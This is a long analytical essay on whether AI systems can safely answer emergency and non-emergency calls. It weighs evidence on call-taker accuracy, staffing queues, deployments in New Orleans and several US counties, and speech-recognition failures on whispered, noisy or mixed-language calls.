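Results were worse on most measures for calls with a nurse than for calls without one. The most serious kind of under-triage, giving the lowest priority to a patient whom the crew put in the top group, occurred in 3.8% of calls with a nurse and 1.4% of the others.

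These results don't show that nurses make triage worse, because call-takers decided when to ask for one. They had no rules for this and presumably asked when a call was confusing. The groups also differed in how sick the patients were. Crews judged 45% of the patients to be most urgent when the call-taker had worked alone, but 33% when a nurse had helped. The study also included only calls that led to an ambulance, so it left out cases where a nurse recognised that a patient could safely do without one, which may be the main contribution nurses make.

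Some of the gap in sensitivity reflects differences in caution rather than skill. Calls with a nurse received the top priority half as often, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. For a simple split into urgent and not urgent, the area under the curve is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It was 0.61 without a nurse and 0.57 with one. That difference is much smaller than the gap in sensitivity, and could easily arise if the calls with a nurse were harder.

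Other comparisons also give little sign that a medical background matters much for recognising an arrest. Every call-taker in a Danish sample had one, while 53% of those in a Swedish sample did not, and the two groups recognised arrests about equally well. Practice at the specific task seems more useful. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that recognition of arrests rose from 82% to 93% at a centre that trained its staff to follow their protocol on every call, and from 55% to 69% at another that introduced a protocol together with training. At a third centre, recognition rose from 72% to 81% after call-takers began asking callers to count breaths aloud and hold the phone to the patient's mouth. Almutairi and colleagues report that online training raised British recognition of stroke from 63% to 80%. These gains all come from before-and-after comparisons, so something else may have changed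 at the same time, but they suggest that a centre's staff could make fewer errors than they do now, and that an AI that outperforms untrained staff might still do worse than trained ones.

### How much depends on who answers

Averages don't show how much individual call-takers differ. In a small Spanish simulation, *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, six call-takers took between 50 seconds and 3 minutes 48 seconds to recognise the same emergency. One reason is that cardiac arrests are rare, making up fewer than 1% of emergency calls in Copenhagen. In a Finnish study, call-takers who had handled more than four arrests in six years recognised them more often, but many call-takers handle fewer than that.

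Police calls leave even more room for individual judgement. The criminologist Jessica Gillooly, who once took 911 calls, explained to Grant that a call-taker may have seconds to decide whether to label a distressed man a "suicidal subject", a "welfare check" or an "emotionally disturbed person", each with a lower priority than the one before. She wanted to know whether that choice changes what officers believe when they arrive.

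A dangerous scene may cause both a high priority and an alarmed officer, so a link between the two doesn't show that the priority influenced the officer. Gillooly (2022), in *Lights and Sirens*, addressed this by studying a centre in Michigan where callers reached one of 31 call-takers more or less at random. Some call-takers habitually gave higher priorities than others to the same types of call. Chance had spread the dangerous incidents evenly among them, so if officers also rated a scene as more serious when one of these call-takers had answered, the call-taker's label must have influenced them.

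The priority a call-taker assigned influenced how officers rated the incident at the scene. Across 20,764 calls about mental-health crises and public assaults, when a call received a high priority because of who had answered it, officers were about three times as likely as average to rate it high priority themselves. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) summary puts the effect at sixfold for mental-health calls and twofold for assaults. The study measured how officers coded incidents, not whether they used force, so it is plausible but unproven that an alarmed call-taker makes a violent encounter more likely.

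Gillooly's result also weakens the usual way of scoring triage, which compares the call-taker's judgement with the officers'. If officers tend to adopt the priority they were given, a call-taker who overstates urgency will look accurate. An AI scored against responders' opinions would look more accurate than it is for the same reason. It would also treat every caller the same way, so treatment would no longer depend on who answers, but a consistent error would affect the whole city instead of one call-taker's calls.

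### What accuracy scores leave out

Recognising an arrest doesn't help the patient until somebody starts chest compressions, which usually takes longer than recognition. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, analysed 200 Scottish calls in which call-takers gave instructions to untrained callers. After the caller had confirmed that the patient was unconscious and not breathing normally, a median of 151 seconds passed before the first compression, nearly three times as long as Copenhagen's call-takers took to recognise an arrest. An AI that recognised arrests ten seconds faster would therefore help little if it were worse at getting callers to start compressions.

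Callers spend much of that time getting the patient flat on the floor. This took a median of 40 seconds from the instruction, but 136 seconds when the caller thought the patient was too heavy, and in one case it took more than 11 minutes. Upset callers took 65 seconds, compared with 34 for the rest. Once the patient was flat, callers who feared doing harm took 110 seconds to begin compressions, compared with 51 for those who didn't mention this. Other callers thought it was too late, or said they didn't know how.

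Each of these callers needs a different reply. A frail man who cannot move his wife may need to fetch a neighbour, while a woman afraid of breaking her father's ribs needs to hear that doing nothing is far more dangerous. The call-takers succeeded in 94% of the calls, but the sample excluded callers who were away from the patient and arrests that nobody had recognised. Farquharson and colleagues note that elsewhere up to a third of callers who receive instructions never start.

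Calming a distressed caller can be worth the delay. In a Taiwanese study that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe, about 8% of callers were crying, yelling or unable to cooperate. Reassuring them took time, but they then began compressions quickly. The call-taker's composure also matters. Swedish researchers found that calm call-takers asked short, distinct questions and decided quickly, while stressed ones left out essential questions.

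People can also notice what a caller leaves unsaid. Suppose a woman rings about a parking problem, answers every question with one word and goes silent when a man speaks behind her. A good call-taker may guess that she cannot talk freely and switch to yes-or-no questions. None of the accuracy studies above takes this skill into account. Call-takers can also get help from colleagues, which an AI answering alone cannot. Gillooly recalls a veteran dispatcher stepping in to clarify a report she had taken about a trespasser.

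But instinct about voices also misleads people. Bean (2026), in *From 911 Caller to Suspect*, found that people who listened to emergency calls were more suspicious of callers who sounded less urgent and less emotional. Police officers were also more suspicious of men than of women reading the same script, but members of the public were not. The listeners were not call-takers, but a call-taker with the same instinct could doubt someone who is numb with shock.

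### When the alternative is a queue

All of these results apply only if someone answers the call. In *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency*, Duncan (2026) describes how Caitlin Ditta, who had given birth a few weeks earlier, began to bleed heavily at home in Oakland, California, on 4 July 2023. She and her husband called 911 repeatedly, but nobody answered. Duncan estimated in an earlier investigation, *America's 911 dispatchers are straining under pressure*, that hundreds of thousands of American callers wait on hold each year, partly because centres lack staff.

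Hiring has improved slightly. In a 2025 survey by an American emergency-number association and the technology vendor Carbyne, 74% of centres had open positions, down from 82% the year before (EMS1). The average vacancy rate is about 25%, according to Fortune's *Why is America’s 911 system still running on decades-old infrastructure* (2025), and some places lack half their staff. Small centres have few people to spare. VTDigger's *‘Where is your emergency?’* (2026) described the strain on the remaining staff in Hartford, Vermont, in November. A Pennsylvania county hired four outside dispatchers for up to 50 hours a week each (Carey, *911 staffing crunch prompts Pa. county to hire outside dispatchers*, 2026).

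New recruits take a long time to qualify. Of the 144 trainees the Los Angeles Police Department hired in 2024, 66 had fully qualified by the end of October 2025. Nationally, 22% of trainees fail. Those who stay may work shifts of 12 to 16 hours, according to Route Fifty's *911 call centers cope with more calls, fewer workers* (2024). In Carbyne's 2025 survey, nearly 70% of call-takers reported stress before their shifts every day, and the symptom they named most often was reduced performance, according to ISE Magazine's *Burnout, Cyber Vulnerability, and Outdated Technology Threaten Emergency Service Readiness*. Carbyne sells products to these centres and benefits from bad news about them, and the survey does not show how many emergencies tired call-takers miss. Still, it is fair to compare an AI on the night shift with how staff perform at four in the morning.

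At the other extreme, Norwegian law requires centres to answer 90% of medical emergency calls within 10 seconds, and a nurse or paramedic picks up. An AI that answered first in Oslo would save callers almost no waiting and could delay them in reaching someone skilled.

An invented example shows how much the wait matters. Suppose 100 people ring about a cardiac arrest, call-takers recognise 79% of the arrests they hear about, and an AI recognises 70%. With a three-minute queue, ten callers give up.

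| | Call-taker at once | Call-taker after a queue | AI at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers who get an answer | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Arrests recognised | 79 | 71 | 70 |
| Time from dialling to recognition | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

The AI misses nine more arrests than a call-taker who answers at once, with no benefit to offset this. When callers would otherwise wait in a queue, it recognises almost as many arrests as the call-takers do, and three minutes sooner. Farquharson and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of survival falls by 10% for every minute without compressions, so a three-minute delay could reduce a patient's chance by more than a quarter. The AI might therefore be a poor choice on a quiet Tuesday morning but a good one in the same city on New Year's Eve, and a comparison of monthly averages would hide this difference.

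The result also depends on what happens to the 30 callers when the AI misses the cardiac arrest they are reporting. A call-taker may still recognise many of these arrests if the callers keep their place in the queue, but not if the AI closes their calls. The other 70 callers, whose reports the AI recognises as arrests, need someone to talk them through compressions. Unless the AI can do that itself or send them to the front of the queue, they will wait as long as before for instructions.

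## Which calls an AI may answer

A centre's first safety decision is which calls the AI will answer, because the value of an AI call handler depends on who is calling and how long they would otherwise wait. The AI could answer the non-emergency line, a narrow class of 911 calls, or every call.

These scopes differ in what determines whether a caller can safely speak to a machine. On the non-emergency line, it is the caller's choice to dial an ordinary number instead of 911. For a narrow class of 911 calls, the centre sets conditions that its phone system can check before anyone speaks. If an AI answered every call, the AI itself would have to work out who was in danger.

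No American centre is known to let AI answer every call. Centres are quickly adopting AI for non-emergency lines, and the Salt Lake Valley's centre was due to start using it on 4 December 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

### New Orleans and the 200-metre rule

In New Orleans, AI has answered some 911 calls about car crashes since autumn 2023. Each crash brings in 20 or more calls, according to the 911 director, Karl Fasold, in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Centres usually start with the non-emergency line, but Fasold said in NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that he wanted a quick return on the investment. About a third of his call-taker jobs were vacant, according to Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, a case study by the company that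 supplies the software.

Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) gives the full rule. The AI answers only when all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that responders already know about. It tells callers they have reached New Orleans 911, names the site of the crash and asks whether they are calling about it. Any reply other than yes, in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. If the caller says yes, the AI says that 911 knows about the crash, asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and tells them they may hang up otherwise.

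According to Fox News, the AI is not a large language model and cannot end a call, send a crew or decide how urgent a call is. It only has to recognise the word "yes", not identify an emergency. If it cannot understand a caller, it sends them to a human, so most of its failures put callers back in the queue where they would have been anyway.

The rule is hard to apply in three cases. In the first, a driver sees a second crash at the next junction, 150 metres from the one that 911 knows about. If he knows the street names, he tells the AI that this is a different crash and waits for a human. If he doesn't, or assumes that there has been only one crash, he may confirm that it is the same one and hang up. The invitation to stay on the line does not help him, because he doesn't realise that he has anything new to report. Having several callers gives some protection, since only one of them has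 to say that the crash is a different one. But an unclear description of the location could mislead all of them.

In the second case, a man has a heart attack in the traffic jam behind the crash. His wife tells the AI that she is not calling about the accident, and it returns her to the queue. This takes a few seconds, during which no operator was free. The AI cannot set priorities, so she doesn't move ahead of callers with less serious problems. The scheme helps her only by removing some of the callers ahead of her from the queue.

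In the third case, a woman hurt in the crash says yes, hears that 911 knows about it, and hangs up because she believes help is coming. Centres normally ring back people who hang up before anyone answers, but Fasold told Audacy that a call doesn't count as abandoned once the caller has said yes, so staff don't have to ring back. If an ambulance is on its way, she mainly misses out on first-aid instructions. But if the first caller described a minor bump and only a police car is coming, nobody may know she needs an ambulance. The AI could reduce this risk by asking "Is anyone hurt?" before suggesting that callers hang up, and connecting them to a person unless they clearly say no.

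The district reviewed every call the AI handled in its first three months and told Fox News it had found no false positives or false negatives. This is good evidence that the software followed the rule but weaker evidence that the rule is safe, because a recording of the injured woman's call would contain only a correct question, a clear yes and a hang-up. To catch a case like hers, reviewers would have to compare the recordings with what crews found at the scene.

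The number of calls also limits what the review can prove. Carbyne reports more than 3,500 "events" in 90 days. If each event was one call and the review covered a similar number without finding an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200. At this call volume, that could mean about a dozen errors a year.

The benefits seem modest too. Carbyne reports that redundant calls fell by more than 30% among those the AI triaged. By the same assumption, that is about 12 calls a day at a centre that takes more than a thousand. They matter more than 12 calls spread evenly over the day would, because they come when every operator is busy. Carbyne also reports that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds sooner "on average", but "up to" makes it hard to know what the average was.

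The scheme attracted little notice until 28 July, when Tyler (2026) described it in the Shreveport Times as a new tool under test. The original headline was *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human*, although the article explained that callers with a different emergency would reach a person. The district objected publicly, and on 10 August the newspaper updated the article with the full rule and a new headline, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*.

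By then the original headline had caused alarm. One commenter quoted by TechSpot wondered what would happen if someone who could not speak freely pretended to order a pizza and an AI answered. In New Orleans, a pizza order wouldn't count as a yes, so the caller would go to a human. If an AI ran the whole conversation, it would have to recognize that the order was a disguised request for help.

### What happens on non-emergency lines

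On most of these lines, the AI keeps the call unless something prompts it to hand over, which is the reverse of the rule in New Orleans. One widely used assistant is Ava, made by the Seattle company Aurelian. According to SNO911's *Aurelian Primer* (2024), the centre in Snohomish County, Washington, planned for Ava to send emergencies to the 911 lines and to record the details of other calls on a digital card, with a transcript, for staff. If Ava could not deal with a problem, it would tell the caller that staff would follow up.

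Some centres give the AI less freedom. Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* describes software in Arlington County, Virginia, that compares the caller's stated reason with lists of phrases for problems such as storm damage or a towed car. The software then asks the caller to confirm the match. If the caller says no, the call goes to a call-taker. Callers who confirm the match can get a text message with a link to the right web page.

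Centres can also widen the scope in stages. Fairfax County, Virginia, first tried its AI in August 2025, in a short test limited to calls that did not need police, firefighters or an ambulance. In 2024, more than 30% of calls to the county's non-emergency line were simple questions or requests for information. A planned second phase would add reports of incidents such as a theft several days earlier. In Kitsap County, Washington, Ava goes further and creates a request for a police response when a caller needs one, according to Bainbridge Review's *Kitsap 911 adds AI non-emergency line* (2026).

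Limiting an AI to certain subjects, however, doesn't stop people from calling about others. The AI can't tell whether a call is about a permit or chest pain until the caller explains, so it still has to recognise the emergencies it isn't meant to handle.

### Results from non-emergency lines

Centres report how many calls their AI answers much more often than they report what happens to those calls. For example, CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) says that the AI in Lake County, Indiana, answered more than 35,000 calls within months, but does not give their outcomes.

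Fairfax County officials expected their AI to manage more than 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, according to the county's award entry, *AI Assistive Technology for 9-1-1 Operations* (2026). FFXnow's *AI-supported system recruited to help Fairfax County handle 911 calls* (2024) reports that the county had received 506,940 such calls by 1 October 2024, a pace of about 676,000 a year. The projection therefore covers nearly nine in ten non-emergency calls, far more than the simple questions of the first test. The award entry gives neither a transfer rate nor a count of missed emergencies.

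Snohomish has released a figure for emergencies, but only for one storm. In the storm's first 48 hours, about 2,500 people called the non-emergency line, and Ava transferred 149 of them, or 6%, as potential emergencies, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One was a woman whose husband had a health condition and was trapped in a chair lift between floors. The figure doesn't show how many of the 149 calls were emergencies, or how many of the other 2,350 or so were. Ava has now handled more than 200,000 calls there.

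The table lists the share of calls that AI handled without staff in five other places. The figures for Monterey come from NTIA, and those for Oregon's Willamette Valley come from Norcross's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026). Volusia's are from FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*, and Richmond's are from GeoComm's *Why AI Needs Public Safety Grade Location Intelligence*. The Jefferson County share is calculated from Jeffcom 911's *April 2026 Monthly Report* (2026), on the assumption that every non-emergency call goes to the AI first.

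| Centre | Calls to the AI | Handled without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson County, Colorado | 25,280 in April 2026 | about 45% |
| Monterey County, California | 9,635 in April 2024 | 30% |
| Richmond, Virginia | no figure | 10–15% |
| Volusia County, Florida | no figure | 98.5% "resolved" |
| Willamette Valley, Oregon | no figure | 60.7% |

These percentages measure how much work the AI saves, not how safely it handles calls. An AI could reach 60% by settling simple matters well or by failing to transfer callers who needed a person. Volusia's 98.5% is the share of "non-emergency reports" resolved. If the AI itself decided which calls were non-emergencies, that figure leaves out every emergency it recognised and counts any it missed as resolved. Richmond's low share may reflect caution, but independent testers there found that the AI transferred calls inconsistently.

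Willamette Valley's centre aimed to have its AI handle at least 40% of calls. Such a target is risky without a matching limit on missed emergencies, because the AI can also meet it by transferring too few callers to a person. Callers there can reach a person by saying "dispatcher" three times, which is easy for someone reporting a parking problem but may be too difficult for someone who is confused or whispering.

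Jefferson County's unusually detailed monthly figures raise doubts about whether AI speeds up 911 answering, as centres often claim. In April 2026, staff answered 92.4% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, up from 88.1% a year earlier. Jeffcom 911 credits its new AI and more staff at peak hours. But the centre had already reached 92% in November 2025, before the new AI replaced an earlier one in mid-December. The new AI may still have helped, since the figure rose to 95% in February, when staff had to take 46% of the non-emergency calls made to the AI, down from 65% in May 2025. By April, staff were taking 55% of those calls, and the share of 911 calls answered within 15 seconds had returned to its November level.

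No centre in the table reports how many emergencies its AI missed. News reports tend to describe successful transfers. In Volusia, a caller reported a crash without injuries, and Ava transferred the call when a passenger mentioned chest pains (ClickOrlando, 2025). In Kitsap, it transferred a caller who was following a suspected drunk driver, according to KIRO 7. CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes a transfer in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, after a reporter called about chest pain. Chest pain is one of the easiest warning signs to recognise, so these cases show that the transfer works but not how often the AI fails to use it.

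Waukesha County (2026) reports that a dispatcher reviews every non-emergency call its AI processes. This review could catch emergencies the AI missed and show how many there were, but it protects the caller only if the dispatcher reads the record within minutes.

### Why emergencies reach the ordinary number

Some people who call the non-emergency number don't realise they have an emergency. A man whose arm has gone numb may call it because he doesn't want to bother anyone, and people with mild stroke symptoms often hesitate in this way. Others know it's an emergency, but 911 would connect them to a centre near their own phone rather than near the person who needs help. A son in Chicago who is worried about his mother in Green Bay has to call her local centre's non-emergency number.

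A call can also become an emergency partway through, as happened with the Volusia crash. In a storm, people ring whichever number they think will answer. People also call 911 about non-emergencies. Aurelian's co-founder, Max Keenan, told FOX 13 Seattle that he had the idea for Ava after a salon owner gave up waiting on a non-emergency line and dialled 911 about a traffic problem.

Even if emergencies are a small share of these calls, a busy line will receive many of them. Brown County, Wisconsin, took about 160,000 non-emergency calls in 2025, according to WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). If 1% of them were emergencies and an AI recognised 95% of those, it would miss 80 of 1,600 emergencies a year, or about three every two weeks. The centre could truthfully report the same result as only one missed emergency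 per 2,000 calls.

Whether 80 is too many depends on what would have happened without the AI. Willamette Valley's callers were waiting up to 25 minutes on the non-emergency line, and Fairfax's up to 30. An AI that answers at once could get the woman with the trapped husband through to a dispatcher when she would otherwise still be on hold.

An AI that misses an emergency may do more harm than a long wait. A caller stuck on hold may lose patience and dial 911, but a caller may reasonably stop trying to get help if the AI takes down the details and promises that someone will follow up. To judge whether its AI does more good than harm, a centre has to count the people the AI wrongly reassured as well as those it transferred quickly. How much suspicion should trigger a transfer is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

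### How far to widen the scope

The main argument for wider use is that callers are still waiting. Los Angeles police received 2,948,076 calls to 911 in 2024 and answered 2,400,789, according to LAPD (2026). The other 19% must include accidental calls and people who rang again, so it doesn't measure how many emergencies went unanswered. Some centres answer promptly only by overworking their staff. The sheriff's 911 centre in King County, Washington, meets its target for answering calls, but some employees work a lot of mandatory overtime, according to King County's *Opportunities to Better Support 911 Callers with Behavioral Health Concerns* (2026).

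Vendors, some directors and the federal government make this case. Alex Dizengof, a co-founder of Carbyne, told Governing that callers with a heart attack wait behind people reporting the same crash. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) calls AI "a present-day necessity" and recommends faster adoption. It credits AI with cutting non-emergency calls by up to 40% in Jefferson County and by 36% on average in Monterey. NTIA based its conclusions on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, who can judge the effect on workload better than the effect on callers.

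None of these advocates proposes that AI handle a cardiac arrest alone. Dizengof's complaint could also be addressed with every emergency caller still speaking to a person. An AI could ask waiting callers what has happened and move the most urgent forward. However, a caller whose emergency the AI failed to recognise would wait longer as others moved ahead.

Even some directors who use AI enthusiastically elsewhere want a human on every emergency call. "When people call 911 they want to talk to a human being," Kurt Mills, Snohomish's director, told FOX 13 Seattle. He added that a 911 call could go in 500 different directions and needs a person to guide it. Officials in Fairfax, Brown County and Salt Lake also keep 911 calls with their staff. *911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026) describes many people as doubtful about giving such a sensitive task to bots.

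The evidence on human call-takers supports this position more strongly than callers' preferences alone do. Once the call-taker recognises a cardiac arrest, a frightened caller still has to move the patient and begin compressions. An AI that can only transfer calls cannot help the caller do this, and none of the deployments above tests an AI that can. Until someone tests one, the case for letting AI take every 911 call depends on the assumption that it would do better than leaving callers in a queue.

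A narrow scope can also widen without anyone deciding that it should. New Orleans lets its AI answer only when all operators are busy, so if the centre lost staff, the AI would answer more calls under the same rule. SNO911 and WTAQ report assurances from Snohomish and Brown counties that AI on the non-emergency line will not reduce staffing. Staffing affects safety as well as jobs, because every transfer needs a person free to take it. To check that such assurances are being kept, a centre could publish how often its AI answers because no operator is free, and treat a rise as a reason to hire.

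## Understanding what the caller says

Even the narrow rule in New Orleans depends on software recognising the word "yes" from someone standing beside a wrecked car. An AI that takes a full report has to understand much more, often from a caller who is crying or shouting over other people.

Developers build voice agents in two main ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model chooses a reply, and a third program speaks it. A direct-audio model takes in sound and produces speech without those stages. The language model in a cascade works only from the transcript, so a supervisor can see whether a bad decision began with a misheard word. A direct-audio model may supply a separate transcript, but it may not match what the model responded to.

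### Finding speech in the sound

Many systems first run a voice activity detector, a small program that decides whether sound contains speech. Some then discard any sound the detector doesn't classify as speech. This works well for a person dictating an email, but the detector may miss the words of an emergency caller who is whispering from a wardrobe or has put the phone on the floor to do chest compressions. The system may also discard the patient's gasps, which some call-takers ask to hear.

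*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) measured how dropping apparent silence affects the recognition of whispered English. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Whisper, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI, had an error rate of 10.1% when it received all the sound and 51.4% when a detector first dropped apparent silence.

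Commercial products also varied widely. Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe both had error rates of about 7% on quiet speech, but on whispered speech Zoom's rose to 34.7% and OpenAI's to 8.8%. Most of these results come from one person reading aloud, but the pattern held when the team used recordings of 107 people. Four systems lost between 7% and 31% of the whispered words, while six others lost under 2%. A centre can therefore avoid much of this problem by testing products on whispered speech before choosing one.

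### Turning sound into words

Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that speech recognisers still struggle with accents, noise and emotional speech, even though they now do so well on many standard tests that their scores barely differ. Recordings of real emergency calls are rarely public, so researchers mostly measure these weaknesses on substitutes.

In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played recorded lines at telephone quality to three voice agents that negotiated freight rates. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) used police body-camera recordings, in which people move about and talk over each other. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) tested stroke survivors who were naming things in single words. In *TRIDENT*, Galbraith,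 Sutherland and Morgan (2025) cite results for Jamaican Patois.

| Speech | Source | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish at telephone quality, one speaker | Popoca Moran and colleagues | 1.5–6.0% |
| Quiet English, one speaker | Mansoor and colleagues | 6.9–13.6% |
| Whispered English, same speaker | Mansoor and colleagues | 5.0–46.6% |
| Single words after a stroke, Whisper tuned for the task | *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* | 26% |
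| Police body cameras | *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* | 32% |
| Jamaican Patois, Whisper tuned for it | Galbraith and colleagues | 30% |
| Jamaican Patois, Whisper untuned | Galbraith and colleagues | 89% |

The tests used different software and speakers, so the table doesn't show how much harm each condition does by itself. The body-camera figure comes from only 484 words. Still, a vendor's result on clean speech is a poor guide to how its product will handle a difficult call.

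*Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) measured the effect of noise by adding four kinds of background sound to 99 synthetic German dialogues and running them through six speech recognisers. Accuracy held up until the speech was only slightly louder than the noise, when the error rate was about 6 percentage points higher than in near-ideal conditions. When the noise was louder than the speech, the error rate was about 20 points higher. Noise from a crowded public space caused the most errors. Background chatter had little effect, though a second person shouting into the same phone would interfere more than a general murmur. The synthetic voices also never panicked, so real callers may be harder to transcribe.

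Cleaning up the sound first may not help. On the body-camera recordings, software that enhanced the speech consistently made the transcripts worse.

Fear changes the voice. Galbraith and colleagues cite an analysis of life-threatening emergencies in which speakers' average pitch rose from 124 to 200 hertz. They also argue that frightened Caribbean speakers tend to slip from standard English into creole, which speech recognisers transcribe worst. If so, a recogniser that accurately transcribes a Jamaican accountant at work could mistranscribe her when she calls because her house is flooding. Software that judges emotion from the voice is a weak substitute for recognising the words. One such system was right 63% of the time on a standard test set but only 45.6% on real emergency calls. It would also miss the urgency when an off-duty nurse calmly reports a cardiac arrest.

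Speech recognisers can also miss one of the languages when a caller mixes two. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in two languages and set the recognisers to English only. Three of the systems lost the other language in 86% to 99% of the recordings. Selecting both languages cut this to between 33% and 46%. Three other systems lost it in at most 20% of recordings. If a mother gives her address in English and then describes her child's breathing in Urdu, the transcript could therefore look clean but omit what she said about the breathing.

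Slurred speech is a particular problem because it is also a sign call-takers use to recognise a stroke. A poor speech recogniser garbles the caller's words, but a very good one may turn them into clean text, which hides the slurring from a language model that reads only the transcript. Comparable figures for children and very old people on emergency calls are scarce.

### Why average word error misleads

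Word error rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose a caller says this 20-word sentence: "My dad's on the kitchen floor, he came off a chair, he's gone a funny colour and he's not breathing." Two invented transcripts of this sentence show what the score misses.

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My dad's on the kitchen floor, he came off a chair, he's gone a funny colour and he's breathing" | 1 | 5% | Questions about a fall |
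| "My dad's in a kitchen floor, he came off the chair, he's gone a funny colour and is not breathing" | 4 | 20% | Cardiac arrest response and chest compressions |

The first transcript has a quarter of the errors, but acting on it could kill the patient. Real speech recognisers do reverse meanings like this. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), Whisper turned "small" into "huge" and a quarter past six into 4.15.

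Errors also tend to cluster in the words that matter most. The two cascades that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested had overall error rates of 6.0% and 4.9% but got about 13% of the amounts of money wrong, compared with 2.9% for the direct-audio model. On an emergency line, the equivalent words would be house numbers, ages and doses. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested 12 recognisers on conversations between responders and bystanders and found that accuracy over the whole conversation did not always reflect accuracy on the symptoms. Conversely, in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), versions tuned to British dialects sometimes coped better with the accents despite a worse overall score.

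Street names are especially difficult. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested 15 recognition models on American street names and found an average error rate of 44%. They calculated that the mistakes would send someone twice as far from the right place when the speaker's main language was not English.

One-word answers, which triage depends on, can be harder to transcribe than full sentences because the recogniser has no surrounding words to use. In *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice*, untuned Whisper had an error rate above 90% on single words from healthy people, compared with about 3% on continuous speech. Those words came from a naming test, and newer recognisers may do better on "yes" and "no". Callers also answer with sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech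 Recognition* describes evaluations in which Google and Amazon systems got these sounds wrong more than 90% of the time.

### Knowing when the caller has finished

In ordinary conversation, people usually start to reply within a fifth of a second. The three agents in the freight test took a median of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds to give a real answer, and about a second longer if they had to consult another program, as an emergency agent might when looking up an address. A frightened caller who hears nothing for three seconds may think the line has gone dead, or start talking again just as the reply begins. The software behind the two cascades underreported the wait by 9% and 22%, so a centre should measure the delay from the caller's end.

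An agent can reply sooner by waiting for a shorter silence, but then it will interrupt more people. Emergency callers often stop to sob, catch their breath or check the patient. A man may say "he's breathing", look again and add "no, he isn't". If the AI takes the pause as the end of his turn, it may record the first answer and talk over the second. Callers in the Western Australian study contradicted themselves in much the same way, and most of their patients were in cardiac arrest.

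An agent can also mistake a sign of attention for an answer. Popoca Moran and colleagues played an "ok" while each agent was speaking, as a listener might say to show they were following. One cascade then recorded an agreed price in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15, while the direct-audio model never did. The numbers are small and the agents used default settings, but the same mistake could easily happen on an emergency call. An AI giving first-aid instructions might record that compressions had begun when the caller's "ok" meant only that she was listening.

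### Callers who cannot speak freely

Silent calls are common. In one week in September 2023, 602 of the 2,772 emergency calls to police in Wiltshire, England, were silent, according to ITV News' *A fifth of 999 calls to Wiltshire Police are silent* (2023). Many silent calls are accidents, but others come from people who are hiding, choking or standing next to someone who has hurt them.

In Britain, a BT telephone operator answers emergency calls first. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Silent solution guide* explains that the operator may ask a caller who can't speak to cough or tap the phone, and connects the call to the police after hearing anything suspicious. If a mobile caller makes no sound and the operator still can't decide, the caller hears a 20-second recorded message asking them to press 55. The operator keeps listening, and the call ends if the caller doesn't press the keys.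 Doubtful landline calls go straight to the police, because people are less likely to ring from a landline by accident.

The number of calls explains the filter. In October 2016, these processes screened out about 750,000 calls, according to NPCC's *Police should review and improve the information given about Silent Solutions* (2016), from Britain's police chiefs. About 60,000 callers reached the police that month without asking for them, because of background noise or something else suspicious. But the filter can fail people who don't know how it works. IOPC's *Make Yourself Heard*, from the police watchdog, describes a woman who was murdered by her partner. She had wrongly believed that the police had her number and would come if she made a silent call.

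Massachusetts takes the opposite approach and sends help if a silent caller doesn't respond to any of the call-taker's checks. Under the Massachusetts State 911 Department's *Silent Call Procedures For VESTA Pallas or Meridian* (2008), the call-taker first checks for a text telephone, which deaf callers use to type, and then asks the caller to press 1 for police, 2 for fire or 3 for an ambulance. The caller can then press 4 for yes and 5 for no to answer questions, including whether the address on the call-taker's screen is correct. This is safer for the silent caller, but it would be hard to sustain with Britain's volume of accidental calls.

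To match these procedures, an AI would have to detect coughs, taps, keypad tones and background sounds of a struggle, which a voice activity detector may discard. It would also have to check for text telephones. It couldn't simply ask everyone to press a key, because requiring text-telephone users to do so breaks American disability law, according to official guidance reproduced by Corada.

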